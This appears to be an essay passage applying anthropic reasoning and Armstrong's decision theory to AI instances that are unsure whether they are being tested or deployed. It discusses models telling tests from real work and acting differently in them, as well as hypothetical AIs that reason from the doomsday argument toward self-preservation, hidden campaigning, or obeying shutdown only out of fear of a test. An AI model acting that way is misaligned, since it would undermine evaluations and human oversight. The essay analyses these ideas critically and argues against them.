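expected gain = ½ × 2(1 − x) − ½ × x = 1 − 3x/2

This is positive for any price below two thirds of a pound, so she bets as though tails had a probability of 2/3, the answer SIA gives. If she instead cares about the average gain per waking, the two purchases on tails count as one, the expected gain is ½ − x, and she should pay no more than 50p, as SSA would suggest. Both calculations use the coin's ordinary probability of ½, and she can do them on Sunday and resolve to follow the result.

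For selfish agents, the price depends on what selfishness means. Suppose one person is created if the coin lands heads and two if it lands tails. Someone who cares only about her own body should bet like the first Beauty, but someone who also identifies with whichever similar person exists on heads should bet like the second. Armstrong takes this as a sign that selfishness is not a stable idea, and he needs an extra principle to handle it.

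Suppose each tested instance of a model can buy a coupon that pays £1 if its world is Small. If the instances want the largest total gain, they should pay at most 1p. If they paid 50p each, the million tested instances would together gain £500,000 in the Small world and lose £500,000 in each of the 99 Large ones, an average loss of £490,000 per world. But if they want the largest average gain per episode, they should pay up to 83p, because a loss in a Large world is spread over 1,001 million episodes and a gain in the Small world over only 2 million.

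The average also depends on who is included. If the instances also care about a predecessor's 1,001 million episodes, the top price falls from 83p to 2p. SSA gave the same figures for the probability of Small without and with the predecessor in the reference class. Armstrong notes that changing the reference class changes the probabilities of someone who accepts SSA, just as changing the population an average utilitarian cares about changes her decisions.

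Armstrong also builds a pair of bets that reproduces the doomsday argument without any unusual belief. Suppose one fair coin decides between Small and Large, and a second fair coin has no effect on deployment. An instance can choose to receive £1 if the first coin brings Large, or £1 if the second lands heads. If it cares about the total, it has no preference. If it cares about the average, it should bet on the second coin. That bet is worth about 250 times as much to it, because half of the time the pound would be shared among only 2 million episodes. An onlooker might think the instance considered Small more likely, though it agrees that both coins are fair. Armstrong calls the human version a quirk of the average utilitarian's preferences. A developer therefore couldn't infer a model's beliefs about D from its bets alone.

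### Choices that stand or fall together

All of this assumes that an instance may treat its choice as determining what the others do. Evidential decision theory allows this, because the choice is good evidence of what identical copies choose. Causal decision theory doesn't, because it counts only an act's effects, and one instance's purchase doesn't cause another's.

Armstrong observes that a person who uses SSA with evidential decision theory generally acts like one who uses SIA with causal decision theory. For example, suppose Beauty can buy a ticket each time she wakes that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. Under SSA she gives tails a probability of 1/2 and counts two purchases, while under SIA she gives it 2/3 and counts only the current purchase. Either way, the most she will pay per ticket is about 67p. But if she gives tails 2/3 and also counts both purchases, she counts her second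 waking twice, in the probability and in the payoff, and her limit rises to 80p. She would then buy tickets at 75p and lose an average of 12.5p each time the experiment is run.

An instance could make the same mistake about testing by counting the copies twice. Under SIA it gave Heavy testing a probability of 91%, which equals Heavy testing's share of the expected tests. If the instance multiplies by the number of tests again to account for all the copies making the same choice, it gets 99.99%. Armstrong's procedure avoids this by starting from the probabilities an outsider would give and counting the copies only once, in the consequences.

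Two instances reading different texts are not identical, so it is less clear that their choices are linked. Armstrong extends his theory to such cases with what he calls a self-confirming linking. If two agents both assume they will decide alike, and each chooses accordingly, they may in fact decide alike, which makes the assumption true. This doesn't work for every pair. A selfish agent and an altruistic one, for example, would choose differently even if both assumed they were linked. Agents that want different things also need an agreed way to divide the gains, which his theory does not supply.

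### Most of the work is in the large deployment

An instance rarely has to bet on D. Its task is to tidy accounts, and how it does so depends largely on a disposition it shares with every other instance of the model.

If the AI accepts the 83% probability of Small, the expected number of deployed episodes is about 0.8 million from Small and 165 million from Large, so Large accounts for about 99.5% of the total. If the instances share a policy and each deployed episode matters about equally, they should choose that policy mainly for the large deployment, even though they think a small one is more likely. This doesn't count the copies twice, because SSA gives a world no extra weight for its size. Under Armstrong's theory, the calculation would start from the outsider's 1% probability of Small, and Large would account for 99.999%.

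The difference between 83% and 1% can matter if the work is much more valuable in a small deployment. At 83%, a policy that favors Small at the expense of Large is worth choosing only if the good it does per episode in Small is at least about 200 times the harm it does per episode in Large. At 1%, the good would have to be about 99,000 times the harm. For a model that might serve either a few medical laboratories or a billion casual users, the ratio could fall between these thresholds, and then the model's theory of self-location would affect what it should do. The theory makes no difference to a model tidying accounts, because careful work is right for either kind of customer.

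Reducing Suffering argues similarly that we should act as if the multiverse is very big because we can have more impact if it is. Without a limit, this reasoning lets a tiny probability of a huge deployment outweigh everything else. This is a general problem with maximising expected value, as Armstrong says of the altruistic presumptuous philosopher, who bets at enormous odds on the larger universe because all his copies there would win too.

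A tested instance could have one policy for tests and another for real work, but its test policy would affect customers whenever it mistook real work for a test. With the earlier rates, where 80% of tests and 5% of real jobs look like tests, a policy for suspicious-looking episodes would apply to 800,000 tests and an expected 49.5 million real jobs, so about 98% of those episodes would involve a real customer. At GPT-5.2's much lower rate of unprompted suspicion, the figure would still be about 40%, assuming every test is a test for scheming. If an instance took less care whenever a firm looked invented, real firms with bland names and short invoices would get worse accounts.

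### What an AI might do with the belief

In the more alarming proposals, an AI applies the doomsday argument to its place among all AI systems and expects the total to stop growing soon. An AI that wanted to survive might then treat people and other AIs as threats. A well-meaning one might campaign against further AI development or press for drastic safety measures, and hide its reasons in case people found them absurd. Using SIA would not necessarily make an AI sensible either, since an AI that favoured hypotheses with many observers might decide that microbes are conscious and that their welfare matters more than ours.

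One published estimate puts the added chance of a catastrophe from this at about 0.1%. It multiplies eight guesses, including a 10% chance that the argument is valid for AIs, a 40% chance that the AI has a strong drive to preserve itself, and a 20% chance that its actions succeed in causing a catastrophe. If every guess were twice as high as it should be, the correct result would be about 0.0004%. The author calls the number illustrative and possibly wrong by orders of magnitude, so relying on it would be a mistake.

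The aggressive scenario also requires the AI to mistake the total number of observers for a fixed budget, so that fewer other observers would leave more for itself. The doomsday argument, if it works, is evidence about the size of the total, but it doesn't fix that total, any more than Adam's resolution could make a deer appear. An AI might still make this mistake, as people do, and it might pick up the argument from its training data whether or not the argument is sound. That is a reason to notice what models conclude about these questions, though I know of no evidence that any model has acted on such a conclusion.

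*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a survey of research directions, is more hopeful. It suggests that an AI might be more willing to obey a shutdown command if it still thought, after its release, that it might be in a test, because it would expect refusing in a test to prevent its deployment. The survey uses the term "self-indication uncertainty" (not another name for SIA) for an AI's uncertainty about which of its copies it is, including whether it is in a test, in deployment or on a hacker's computer. It suggests that some such uncertainty may even be necessary for the humility people want in AI systems, but leaves that question open. It also warns that an AI able to wonder whether it is in a test might learn to tell, and then behave differently in tests, which would make them useless as a check on its safety.

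An AI that accepts correction only because it might be in a test also has less reason to do so as tests become a smaller share of its episodes. On Large, that share is one in a thousand, so the motive would be weakest where the most customers depend on it. The survey's other idea seems stronger. It compares a model's copies to a political party's supporters, each of whom is tempted to stay at home because the party looks sure to win. A supporter who asks what would happen if all the others reasoned the same way has a motive to vote. An instance that asks this about its own conduct has a reason to behave well that doesn't depend on whether anyone is testing it.

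Anthropic's published constitution for Claude gives similar advice. It describes Claude's decisions about how to respond as "more like *policies* than individual choices", because so many people send Claude messages, and it recommends imagining a thousand different users sending the same message. For the instance with the accounts, those thousand senders would include some evaluators and some real bookkeepers who left a password in the wrong folder. The instance can choose the best single response to all of them without knowing which one sent the message.

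The constitution also warns that a series of plausible steps can lead to a conclusion that would be harmful to act on, and that a model's errors may be repeated across many conversations. It therefore asks Claude to keep a strong prior towards conventional, expected behaviour, and to raise a concern, ask for clarification or decline to continue rather than take drastic steps of its own. The inference from one test to a small deployment is such a chain, and several of its premises are disputed. An instance can consider the inference, and discuss it if asked, while still leaving the administrator's password unused, telling the firm that the file contains it, and finishing the accounts.
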